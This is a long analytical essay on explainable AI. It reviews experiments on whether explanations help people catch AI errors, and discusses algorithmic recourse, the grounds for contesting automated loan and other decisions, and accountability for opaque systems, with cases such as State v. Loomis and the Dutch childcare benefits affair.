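Several experiments from 2026 measured separately how people responded to right and wrong AI advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also got written explanations. Explanations increased the share of right advice that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they rejected went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Participants with explanations made more correct decisions, but the researchers found no sign that they were better at telling right advice from wrong. Even the most successful group averaged 66.9% correct decisions, while accepting every recommendation would have averaged 75%.

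The AI judged each car from its photographs and technical details together. Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the details alone. When these verdicts agreed, participants who saw them accepted right advice more often (80.0% versus 70.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (25.0% versus 37.5%). They treated agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. Seeing that the verdicts disagreed hardly changed what participants did.

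Neither neutral nor persuasive explanations significantly changed people's accuracy in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 320 people predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. GPT-4o supplied a prediction, either alone or with an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. Extremely persuasive explanations seemed to have less effect, perhaps because they were unconvincing. Reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the accuracy result.

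*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's prediction from that of its explanation by revealing them in stages. Twenty-seven students solved visual puzzles that required inferring a missing panel from a pattern. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing its explanation, which was either a written argument or a heat map. When they saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence barely moved. When they saw the explanation, their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%, but their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a scale of 1 to 5.

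The same researchers then ran two larger experiments, one with visual puzzles and one with questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. In both, they chose questions so that the AI got six out of ten right. The next table shows the main results alongside those from the used-car experiment.

| Experiment and help given | Accepted when AI was right (%) | Corrected when AI was wrong (%) |
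|---|---|---|
| Used cars (Mishra and colleagues), advice without explanation | 69.9 | 40.0 |
| Used cars, advice with explanation | 74.6 | 37.7 |
| Visual puzzles (Cohen and colleagues), answer with AI explanation | 84.2 | 16.2 |
| Visual puzzles, answer with probabilities | 75.8 | 37.5 |
| LSAT (Cohen and colleagues), answer alone | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| LSAT, answer with AI explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 |
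| LSAT, answer with expert explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 |
| LSAT, answer with probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 |

On the LSAT questions, unlike elsewhere, the AI's explanations helped students both accept more right answers and correct more wrong ones. Students who saw the explanations were 72.5% accurate, compared with 48.5% for students who saw only the AI's answers and 60% for the AI alone. Even with explanations, students missed more than half of the AI's errors.

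This result needs to be replicated. Each group had only 20 students, all from technical fields, and each student saw only four wrong answers. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, which are different measures, so one set may be a copying mistake. On the visual puzzles, the differences between the kinds of help were not statistically significant.

Explanations may also have opposing effects on the same person. *Unveiling the Hidden Layer* (Matschak, Ilja and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in an experiment with 200 people who classified prices, feature-based explanations directly reduced harmful reliance on the AI. But they also increased people's trust in the AI's competence and led them to assign it more of the responsibility, and both were associated with more harmful reliance. The evidence for these indirect effects is weaker because the researchers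 controlled who saw explanations but not how much each person trusted the AI. If the indirect effects are real, they could help explain why the average benefit is so close to zero.

### When an explanation is easy to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right. In its five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. In easy mazes, explanations made little difference to overreliance, because people could check the answer just as easily without them. In harder mazes, explanations that made checking much easier reduced overreliance. This suggests that many explanations fail because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task.

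The LSAT experiment fits this account. The questions test verbal reasoning, and a written argument sets out steps that a reader can compare with the question. On the visual puzzles, students had to turn the words back into shapes before they could check anything. But Cohen and colleagues used different AI models for some parts of the two experiments, and the explanations may have differed in quality, so ease of checking may not be the whole reason. Mishra and colleagues mention another study in which inconsistencies within a single explanation made people rely less on wrong answers specifically. A reader can also find a contradiction without redoing the task.

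The loan officer can easily check the explanation "refused because of two missed payments in March and April" by opening the file. The applicant may find a false entry sooner because she knows her own history. If the explanation instead attributes −90 points to missed payments, the officer can confirm that the payments were missed, but she has no obvious way to tell whether 90 points is too many.

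An explanation of this kind may be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the AI reached its answer. For example, a student can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question itself. This works only when the person has something independent to check the explanation against. The doctors could reject the asthma rule because they already knew that asthma was dangerous.

### Catching errors without explanations

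People can sometimes notice that a system is wrong without an explanation. People who judged used cars without explanations rejected 40% of the wrong advice, though that is far from reliable. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people who saw only the AI's predictions followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones. They had their own view of the case and could doubt an output that conflicted with it.

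A lender could instead show the officer how confident the model is. Marusich and colleagues cite earlier work, partly their own, in which people made better decisions when they saw a model's uncertainty as well as its predictions. Other evidence is mixed. On the LSAT questions, students who saw the AI's probabilities corrected somewhat more of its errors than those who saw only its answers, but they accepted fewer of its right answers, and their overall accuracy was about the same. This may be partly because the AI often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers. A confidence score would not help the officer notice errors of this kind.

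An AI's confidence scores may be more useful when a fixed rule, rather than each user's judgment, determines when to accept its answer. For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the results would have been if they had used the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next, and the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The researchers devised this rule after the experiment and applied it to existing answers, so it still needs a proper test.

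Outcome feedback means telling people the correct answer after each decision, so that they can learn when the AI tends to fail. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled and found that only ten included any feedback. They then compared results with and without feedback, again measuring how people with AI performed against either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

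With explanations but no feedback, the human-AI combination did worse by 0.31 (0.11 to 0.48). With both, it did better by an estimated 0.30, but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Marusich and colleagues told every participant the correct answer after each decision, and explanations still did not improve accuracy. But their participants made only 20 decisions after six practice ones, which may be too few to learn from. A bank also never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid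 the loan, so the officer would get feedback on bad approvals but almost none on bad refusals.

The bank could also get an independent second opinion by having the officer judge each application before she sees the model's recommendation, then reviewing every case where the two disagree. Suppose the model is wrong about 20 of 100 applications, and the officer is wrong a quarter of the time, regardless of whether the model is right. They will disagree on 15 of the model's 20 errors and on 20 of the 80 cases it got right. Reviewing those 35 cases would be enough to find three quarters of the model's errors, without anyone knowing why the model made them. The reviewer would still have to decide who was right, but could do so from the applicant's circumstances instead of the model's calculations.

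Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements has a good record. Simply showing people a second opinion is less promising. Mishra and colleagues describe one experiment in which a dissenting second opinion made people rely less on the AI whether or not it was right, and another in which unanimous panels of AI advisers led to overreliance. The value of a second opinion also depends heavily on how independent it is. If the officer and the model both use the same false entry in the applicant's file, they may well both wrongly reject the applicant, and the bank would have no disagreement to review.

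## Can an affected person use an explanation to change or overturn a decision?

A loan applicant may notice a false entry that distorted the model's output and misled the loan officer. If she thinks the refusal was wrong, she can contest it and ask the lender to reverse it. If she accepts the refusal, she can still seek recourse, meaning a better decision later. An explanation that serves one purpose may be useless for the other.

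### Advice that a person can follow

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering its actionable inputs, which include income but not age or marital status. A lender will keep refusing an applicant without recourse for as long as it uses the model, whatever she does.

In symbols, the lender looks for the change a that solves

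min cost(a) subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A

where x is her present application, f is the model and A is the set of changes open to her. An ordinary counterfactual search has no set A, and its answers can be impossible to follow. Under the earlier linear loan formula, the applicant scored 450 against a cut-off of 500. One missed payment fewer would have been enough, but she can't go back and make the payment. Waiting for the points that come with years in the same job would take her twelve and a half years. Raising her monthly income from 3,000 to 4,000 would bring her to exactly 500, so that is probably the best advice available.

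Ustun and colleagues search for such changes with integer programming, an optimisation method that can handle inputs that change in whole steps. For a linear model, it can find the easiest permitted change or show that none exists. A lender could therefore check, before using a model, whether some applicants would have no way to qualify. In experiments on credit scoring, they found that standard practices in model development can significantly affect recourse.

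Advice that names only changeable inputs can still mislead, because changing one input often changes another. Suppose the applicant gets her extra 1,000 a month by moving to a better-paid job. Her years in her current job fall from five to zero, which lowers her score by 20 points to 480, and the lender refuses her again. To be approved after changing jobs, she would have needed to earn 4,400 a month.

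Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, address this problem by looking for the easiest action that would lead to approval, instead of the most similar hypothetical applicant who would be approved. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, summarise their point that a counterfactual shows people what would have to be different, but not how to bring it about. Under the causal approach, the lender predicts the effects of possible actions and recommends the easiest one that would work. This can make advice less demanding as well as more accurate. For example, a counterfactual might include both a higher income and larger savings, when a higher income would lead to larger savings anyway. However, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the method requires a causal model, which a lender that only wants to predict defaults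 has no need to build.

In the best-known moral argument for recourse, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), whose view Huang and Grote also summarise, argue that people can plan their lives only if the institutions around them behave in regular, understandable and correctable ways. An applicant who knows what would get her a loan can work towards it, and towards whatever she wanted the loan for. If the lender turns her down this year and approves her next year for no reason she can see, she has the money but could not have planned on it. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022) argue instead that recourse matters because it gives people real options, so a single recommendation may not be enough. An applicant told to change jobs, for example, may be unable to do that but able to save.

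Both arguments apply best when the refusal was justified. If it wasn't, advice on how to qualify makes the applicant work to correct the lender's mistake. By choosing what to advise, the lender also gains some influence over how people arrange their finances and education, which some philosophers consider paternalistic.

### Why good advice expires

Under the two-input loan rule, an applicant with a steady income and high debt scores 50. The lender tells her that with low debt she would score 90, well above its cut-off of 60. She spends two years clearing the debt and reapplies. Her score is now 90, but the lender has meanwhile raised its cut-off to 95, and it refuses her again. The explanation was true when she received it, but it described a rule that the lender no longer uses. (Nobody can score more than 90 under this small rule, so the lender has in effect stopped lending. With a more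 realistic model, a higher cut-off would shut out only some of the people who had followed its advice.)

Cut-offs can also rise because people follow advice. If a lender has money for 100 loans and gives them to the highest scorers, each refused applicant who clears her debt makes it harder for the others to qualify. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) models this kind of competition and trains a program to give advice that accounts for its own effect on the pool of applicants, with guarantees that the advice stays valid for a chosen period.

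Advice can stop working because people follow it, even if the cut-off never moves. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that uses a model to screen applicants for software jobs. The model has learned that good programmers often have a master's degree in software engineering, or a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Studying for the degree makes someone a better programmer, whereas GitHub activity is a result of being one, and tools can fake it. If the company advises rejected applicants to become more active on GitHub, many of them may use these tools. When the company retrains its model on the new data, GitHub activity no longer predicts ability, and the company rejects the people who followed its advice.

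König and colleagues compared ordinary counterfactuals, causal recourse, and a method that recommends only changes that would make the applicant better qualified. They used five kinds of simulated data and one real dataset, on which the model predicted students' first-year college grades. With the grades data, retraining the model cut the acceptance rate among people who followed the counterfactual or causal advice by nearly 80%. Advice that improved people's qualifications remained valid in every setting. The researchers had set the assumed difficulty of each change so that the other two methods would recommend changing a symptom of ability, so the 80% figure is not an estimate of how often real advice fails.

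König and colleagues also show that advice to improve one's qualifications can fail. In a constructed example, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, so a company that wants better than even odds accepts them all. The people it rejects have no degree and are weaker candidates. If they all get a degree, only about 18% of them will be qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the data, the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree, including those who had one all along. König and colleagues still advise companies to recommend only changes that can improve an applicant's qualifications. Clearing a debt probably meets that standard, since someone who owes less can more easily repay a new loan. But their analysis assumes a fixed cut-off, so it does not cover the move from 60 to 95.

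Another remedy, called robust recourse, is to recommend a larger change, so that most of the models the lender might adopt next would approve the applicant. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) tested this approach in 7,020 experiments on 39 datasets. Advice was more likely to remain valid after a model update if it moved people towards parts of the data with many successful cases and few failures. These cases tend to come from the majority group, so members of other groups often had to make bigger changes. In hiring, a self-taught programmer might have to get a formal degree even though there are other good routes into the job. On most datasets, longer-lasting advice was also associated with a wider gap between groups in the burden of rejection and of following the advice.

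Ganesh and colleagues want lenders to share this burden. Developers often train several models before choosing one, and a lender with k equally good candidates can pick one that honours its earlier advice. If a randomly chosen candidate would approve the applicant with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent candidates would approve her is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.6 and three candidates, the formula gives about 94%. But it covers one applicant at a time, while the lender has to use the same model for everyone, and a model that keeps the advice valid for one applicant may not do so for another. In the experiments, picking the best of ten models kept more of the advice valid, but not always all of it.

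A lender can still raise its cut-off whichever model it picks. The simplest protection would be for the lender to put an expiry date on its advice and promise to honour it until then. Ganesh and colleagues credit Venkatasubramanian and Alfano with the idea that lenders share responsibility for keeping advice valid, and they describe recourse as an implicit contract. A dated promise would make that contract explicit. Lenders might resist this, presumably because they would have to make some loans that they would by then prefer to refuse.

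### What makes a decision wrong?

An applicant who was wrongly refused a loan needs the decision reversed rather than advice. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) sets out when the lender's own standards require that reversal.

The lender wants to lend to people who will repay. A decision is normatively correct if it matches what would actually happen, so that the lender approves the applicant if she would repay and refuses her if she wouldn't. Nobody can know this in advance, so the lender sets a cut-off τ for the probability of repayment. A decision is epistemically correct if it follows from that cut-off and the facts about her:

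d(x) = approve if p(x) > τ, otherwise refuse

Here x stands for her true details and p(x) is the actual probability that someone with those details repays. The lender doesn't know p(x) either. It has a model's estimate, p̂, and the details in its records, x̃, which may contain mistakes. Its actual decision is

d̂(x̃) = approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise refuse

Suppose the cut-off for a loan is an 80% chance of repayment, and 70% of people with the applicant's details repay. Refusing her is epistemically correct, but normatively wrong if she would have repaid. Now suppose that 90% of such people repay, but the model estimates 60%. Refusing her is then epistemically wrong, even if she would have lost her job the following month and defaulted.

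"Normative" refers here to the lender's aims, not to morality. An applicant might object that the cut-off is unjust or that the data reflect past discrimination, but Freiesleben and colleagues set such objections aside. They expect most disputes to be settled by negotiation, not in court, and a lender committed to its own standards should concede when shown good evidence that it has failed to meet them.

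They distinguish four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether she would repay | Relevant facts that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what her true details warrant | Wrong entries in her file, or disagreement among equally good models |
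| Somewhere contestability | The model decides some similar case wrongly | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for some similar case | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

The bottom two levels give the lender little reason to reverse this particular decision, because most models make errors somewhere.

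### Why a suspicious explanation is not enough

Comparing an explanation with common sense can expose a mistake in the model without showing that the contested decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from a dataset of German credit applications. Their model refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344, but they found through a counterfactual search that it would have approved a request for 1,382. Asking for 38 more should not turn a refusal into an approval, so the model has evidently made a mistake. But the mistake could be either the refusal or the approval, and the lender could make the decisions consistent by refusing both requests.

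They use an artificial case to prove that such a refusal can be correct. Each applicant has a rating between 0 and 1 that equals her true chance of repaying, and the lender should approve anyone rated 0.5 or more. The lender's faulty model estimates the chance as 2x for ratings below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest. An applicant rated 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused, while one rated 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and is approved. The refused applicant has found someone very like her whom the model treats better, but the lender should refuse both because their ratings are below 0.5.

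LIME can show even less. For an applicant rated 0.6, it would accurately show that a better rating lowers the model's estimate. That relationship is absurd, but the model correctly approves everyone rated between 0.5 and 0.7, so the bad estimates LIME has found there don't lead to any bad decisions.

Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, are sets of conditions that almost always lead to the same decision in similar cases. In this example, one anchor is that the model approves anyone rated between 0.25 and 0.75. A person who knows that the lender should refuse anyone rated below 0.5 can see that something is wrong, although an applicant rated 0.55 still deserves her approval.

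The German credit model is easy to criticize. It was an oversized decision tree that classified only 68% of test cases correctly, slightly worse than approving everyone, since about 70% of the applicants were good risks. The researchers also chose the refused applicant with the nearest counterfactual. But their logical point does not depend on how bad the model is, and they favor the explanations by assuming that the person's intuition is correct.

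A conflict like this may still help an applicant negotiate. If smaller loans are safer and the lender stands by its approval at 1,382, it can hardly defend refusing the same person 1,344. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn a decision, and they require only the first. By that standard, an applicant refused 1,344 and offered 1,382 would have a good case for a review.

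### Evidence that can overturn a decision

A lender that retrained its model with different random settings might get one that is just as accurate overall but approves this applicant. Disagreement of this kind among equally good models is called predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest training many models by the lender's usual process and counting how many would approve her. They prove that

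P(wrong) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

where P(wrong) is the probability that a model drawn at random from this process decides her case wrongly. If 40 models out of 100 approve her and 60 refuse, then either the 40 or the 60 are wrong, so the probability is at least 40%.

This is not the probability that her refusal was wrong. That probability also depends on how likely it is that approval was the right answer, which the count does not measure. The disagreement shows that the outcome depended on an arbitrary choice of model, which seems a good reason for the lender to review her case, but a weaker reason to approve her. Agreement would not prove much either, because if all 100 models use the same false entry, all 100 may wrongly refuse her.

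False entries are usually easier to act on. Suppose the refused applicant with a steady income has low debt, but a clerk recorded it as high. Her true details would score 90 instead of 50, and the lender would approve her.

Suppose the lender explains the refusal with the Shapley values measured from someone with no steady income and high debt. Income gets +20 and debt gets 0. An applicant who reads that debt made no difference has no reason to check the lender's record of her debt, so the explanation hides the mistake. If the lender measured from someone with a steady income and low debt instead, her debt would get −40, and she would probably notice the error at once.

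A counterfactual would also expose this error. If the lender tells her that it would have approved her with low debt, she can reply that her debt is low. This works because the rule has only two inputs, so there is only one way to reverse the decision. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank has the wrong figure for her debt-to-income ratio, perhaps because of a clerical error, a faulty formula or out-of-date records. In a bigger model, many different changes would get Aisha the mortgage, and the bank might tell her that she needed a larger deposit. That could be true, but it wouldn't help her find the error.

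Huang and Grote point out that the bank could ask Aisha to check its records. If she finds an error, the bank can correct it and run the application again, and neither of them needs to know how the model weighs debt. This is a counterexample to the claim that people can contest a decision only if they know the reasons for it. Aisha does need to know which facts the bank used, but the bank can provide those much more easily than an explanation of the model.

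Freiesleben and colleagues would also give a rejected loan applicant "what-if" access, letting her run the model on a limited set of inputs she chooses. If she proves that an entry is wrong, and the model approves her with the correct one, the lender has to reverse its decision or admit that it doesn't trust its own model.

A file can be accurate and still leave out something important. A student accused of cheating might have early drafts and handwritten notes to show that the work is her own, and a loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. They appeal to the principle of total evidence, which is that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available. In practice, the lender has no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to argue that it changes her chance of repaying enough to matter,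 and the two sides then have to negotiate.

They also offer a proof that decisions based on more evidence are, on average, wrong no more often than decisions based on less. This holds if the lender's cut-off is 50%, but not for cut-offs in general. Suppose the cut-off is 80% and 100 applicants each have an 85% chance of repaying. The lender approves them all and can expect 15 of those decisions to be wrong. The lender then learns that half of the applicants have a 95% chance of repaying and the other half 75%. It now refuses the second half, and the expected number of wrong decisions rises to 40, mostly refusals of people who would have repaid.

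The principle still holds in a different form. A lender with an 80% cut-off is in effect treating a bad loan as four times as costly as a lost good one. With that weighting, the extra evidence reduces the cost of the lender's errors from 60 to 47.5. Extra evidence therefore helps the lender on average, but it can hurt many of the applicants. An applicant who can choose what to submit will submit only the facts that help her, so the lender won't be deciding on the total evidence.

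### Finding grounds for a challenge

A counterfactual may be what a person needs for a discrimination complaint, a kind of complaint that Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who applied for low-skilled service jobs and did badly on the personality tests that employers used to screen applicants. To show that the tests kept him from getting a job, he would need a counterfactual saying that a better result would have got him an interview. He would also need evidence from outside the model that his illness explained the result and had little bearing on the work. Reports from his previous jobs could help show that it had little bearing.

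Counterfactuals that support a discrimination complaint are seldom useful for recourse, because the inputs a company must not use, such as race or age, tend to be ones people cannot change. A company that sends only actionable advice will therefore tend to leave out the evidence of discrimination. Checking each characteristic separately can also miss discrimination. A model might accept a white man but reject a Black woman with the same record, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different. Checking every combination of three such characteristics, with one alternative for each, takes seven counterfactuals, and checking every combination of ten takes 1,023.

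A model can also be reliable in general and wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a patient because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain too little iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. A counterfactual that mentions his diet would help him argue that the usual pattern doesn't apply to him, though he would need to know a fair amount of medicine to recognise this.

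A company can choose which of many true counterfactuals to send, and it has an interest in sending ones that don't embarrass it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this "explanation hacking". Huang and Grote's solution is to let the affected person choose changes to the inputs and run the model on each. Behm could find out whether a better test result would have got him an interview, and then whether a different race would have. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar what-if access, mainly for checking the effect of wrong entries.

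A person who can make enough queries could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others, so the company has to limit the number. People may then waste their few queries because they don't know what to ask. Behm knew about his illness but may not have realised that it was relevant to the test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest providing case workers, an idea they take from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh. A case worker who knows the model and earlier disputes could suggest which queries to try, much as a doctor asks a patient about possible causes of a headache.

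Huang and Grote acknowledge that case workers cost money and that people who learn how a model works may use the knowledge to game it. They add that people who are already well off tend to be better placed to do so. They support the proposal with a philosophical argument and no trial, so their work doesn't show how many wrong decisions people would find this way. They also consider only fully automated decisions. If a loan officer has the final say, the applicant may need to know how the officer used the score as well as how the model produced it.

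### Explanations and the decision to appeal

An explanation may also make people less willing to challenge a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), a press release about the study, gives the results on a seven-point scale. The average intention to appeal was 5.26 among participants given no explanation, 4.46 among those told how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation. Confidence in the reliability of the process rose from 2.82 to 4.22.

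The rulings were imaginary, and people may not act as they said they would. The averages also combine people who had good grounds for an appeal with people who did not. If explanations mainly discourage hopeless appeals, they save time and money, but if they discourage all appeals equally, some wrong rulings will stand that people would otherwise have challenged. The results give some reason to worry about this, because feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, and a person can feel respected by a court that has made a mistake.

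## Who can be held to account when nobody can say why a system acted as it did?

An applicant who contests a loan refusal wants that one decision changed, but a regulator holding the lender to account may ask why it decides loans this way at all. The regulator may fine the lender even if this particular refusal was right.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament or auditor. The forum must be able to question the actor's explanation and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens developed this definition to study European Union institutions, but it fits a bank and its regulator just as well.

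The definition is deliberately narrow. A lender that publishes a long report about its model is transparent but not accountable, because no forum has to scrutinise the report. A lender that answers questions from people who can do nothing about the answers is not accountable either. The consequences need not be fines. Bovens points out that many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone but still get people redress.

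An opaque model interferes with some parts of this relation and leaves others alone.

| Part of the relation | What changes if nobody can follow the lender's model |
|---|---|
| Actor and forum | Nothing. The lender answers to the regulator whatever model it uses. |
| Explanation | The lender can describe its data, tests and refusal rates, but not what caused a particular score. |
| Justification | The lender can defend its choice of model, but can offer no reason for a particular refusal beyond the score. |
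| Questions | The regulator has trouble checking any causal account that the lender gives her. |
| Judgement | She can judge the lender's care and its overall results, but not easily whether a refusal had an improper cause. |
| Consequences | She can still fine the lender, but has trouble matching penalties to each employee's share of the fault. |

Probably the most serious problem is that a regulator who questions a lender may accept an answer she cannot test. This could happen if the lender explains a refusal with a neat set of Shapley values, measured from a baseline that it chose. If the lender instead admitted that it could not explain the refusal, she would at least know that she had no explanation.

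The difficulty in the last row is older than AI. Bovens calls it the problem of many hands, because so many people contribute to what a large organisation does that outsiders cannot tell who did what. A forum can avoid the problem by holding the organisation to account, or by making the person at the top answer for everyone below. It could also pick any member to answer for the whole organisation, which Bovens thinks is seldom fair. Judging each person on their own contribution is fairest but requires the most information. A black box makes individual contributions even harder to judge, because the fault could lie with whoever chose the training data, whoever set the cut-off or the officer who accepted the score.

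### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that sometimes there is nobody to hold responsible at all. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The manufacturer or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does only if they can predict and control its behaviour.
2. If the machine learns, they cannot predict its future behaviour, even in principle.
3. They are therefore not responsible for what it does.
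4. Giving up such machines is not a realistic option.
5. Society therefore faces a gap in responsibility, which its traditional ideas cannot bridge.

The argument also assumes that the machine itself cannot be responsible. That seems right for present purposes, since a forum would achieve nothing by punishing a credit model.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect a retrospective account when something goes wrong. A better account would not close Matthias's gap, because his argument concerns what people could foresee when they put the machine to use. If an investigator discovers a month later exactly why a model refused someone a loan, the lender still could not have predicted the refusal. An explanation helps with this problem only if it comes early enough for someone to act on it, as when the doctors saw the asthma rule before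 any hospital used it.

A more promising reply is that people who deploy a system they cannot explain are answerable for deploying it. Kroll, Huey and colleagues observe in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that choosing such a system over one that people can interpret and govern is itself a design decision. This gives us reason to doubt that nobody is responsible when a system behaves unpredictably. Suppose a bank knows that its fraud detector wrongly freezes one in every 1,000 accounts it checks, and uses it to check 500,000 accounts. The bank cannot predict which customers will wrongly lose access to their money, but it deployed the detector knowing that about 500 would.

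The reply is weaker if no test had hinted at that kind of failure. A forum can then ask whether the bank tested enough, and the answer may be yes. In that case perhaps nobody deserves blame, but somebody may still owe the customers an explanation of the bank's precautions, or compensation. Matthias's argument is about blame, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense requires only that somebody has to answer for what happened. The reply also assumes that the bank had a real choice. A small lender that buys the only scoring service on the market has less to answer for than the company that built it.

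### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

People may be unable to follow a system because it is secret, because it is complex or, as the researcher Jenna Burrell adds, because they lack the expertise to read it. A court can deal with secrecy by ordering disclosure, if necessary only to the parties' experts, and with a lack of expertise by appointing an expert. Only complexity calls for XAI, and even then a simpler model might remove the need.

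Disclosure may disappoint people who misjudge why a system is opaque. Kroll and colleagues point out that a machine-learning system's source code shows how the system learns but not the rule it has learned from the data. Three well-known disputes show how far explanation methods would have helped.

In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin judge cited scores from a program called COMPAS when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. COMPAS used his criminal file and an interview to rate his likelihood of reoffending on a scale from one to ten. Its developer treated the calculation as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor his lawyer could question how it had produced his scores. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016, partly because the judge had other grounds for the sentence and Loomis could check the facts he had supplied. The court also required future reports to warn judges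 about the program's limitations.

The obstacle here was mainly secrecy. The developer's guide describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of five factors, such as age and history of violence, but leaves out the weights. With the weights, Loomis's lawyer could have followed the calculation much as one follows the linear loan formula. He would then have had to argue about whether a judge should give a man a longer sentence because of how people like him have behaved, which is a question of justification that no explanation method could have settled.

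*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* concerned a statistical model that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The school district could dismiss teachers with poor scores. The software company SAS ran the model and kept the calculation secret even from the district, which admitted that it did not check the scores. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could and still failed to reproduce the scores. The calculation was also complex. Each teacher's score depended on data about all the others, so nobody could verify one score on its own.

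In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim that they had been denied due process to go to trial. He saw no need to make SAS reveal its secrets, reasoning that if an agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy of using it. The district settled that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. In effect, the district had to answer for relying on scores it could not defend, even though nobody had explained a single one.

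In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over many years and ordered them to repay their benefits, often in full and over small paperwork mistakes. A model trained on earlier cases helped select applications for checking, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The officials who checked these applications did not know why the model had selected them. When parents asked for their files, the authority withheld documents or blacked out large parts of them.

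An accurate explanation of the model might have exposed the use of nationality early, which would have been valuable. But it would have told a parent only why officials had checked her file. The demand that she repay everything came from a strict reading of the law, which anyone could understand. The country's highest administrative court had the power to help these parents, but it upheld that reading until 2019 and they lost their cases.

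Journalists and members of parliament pursued the matter, a parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. This top-down accountability did not depend on reconstructing any parent's risk score. But it came years too late for many families, and a cabinet's resignation does little to establish what individual officials did.

### When the evidence is somewhere else

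The Houston district had to answer for scores that only its supplier could calculate. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* describes this as a general problem in Europe, where the organisation that must explain a decision often does not hold the evidence it needs. Several companies may contribute to one decision. For example, a lender might buy scoring software from a supplier whose product sends each application to a large language model run by a third company.

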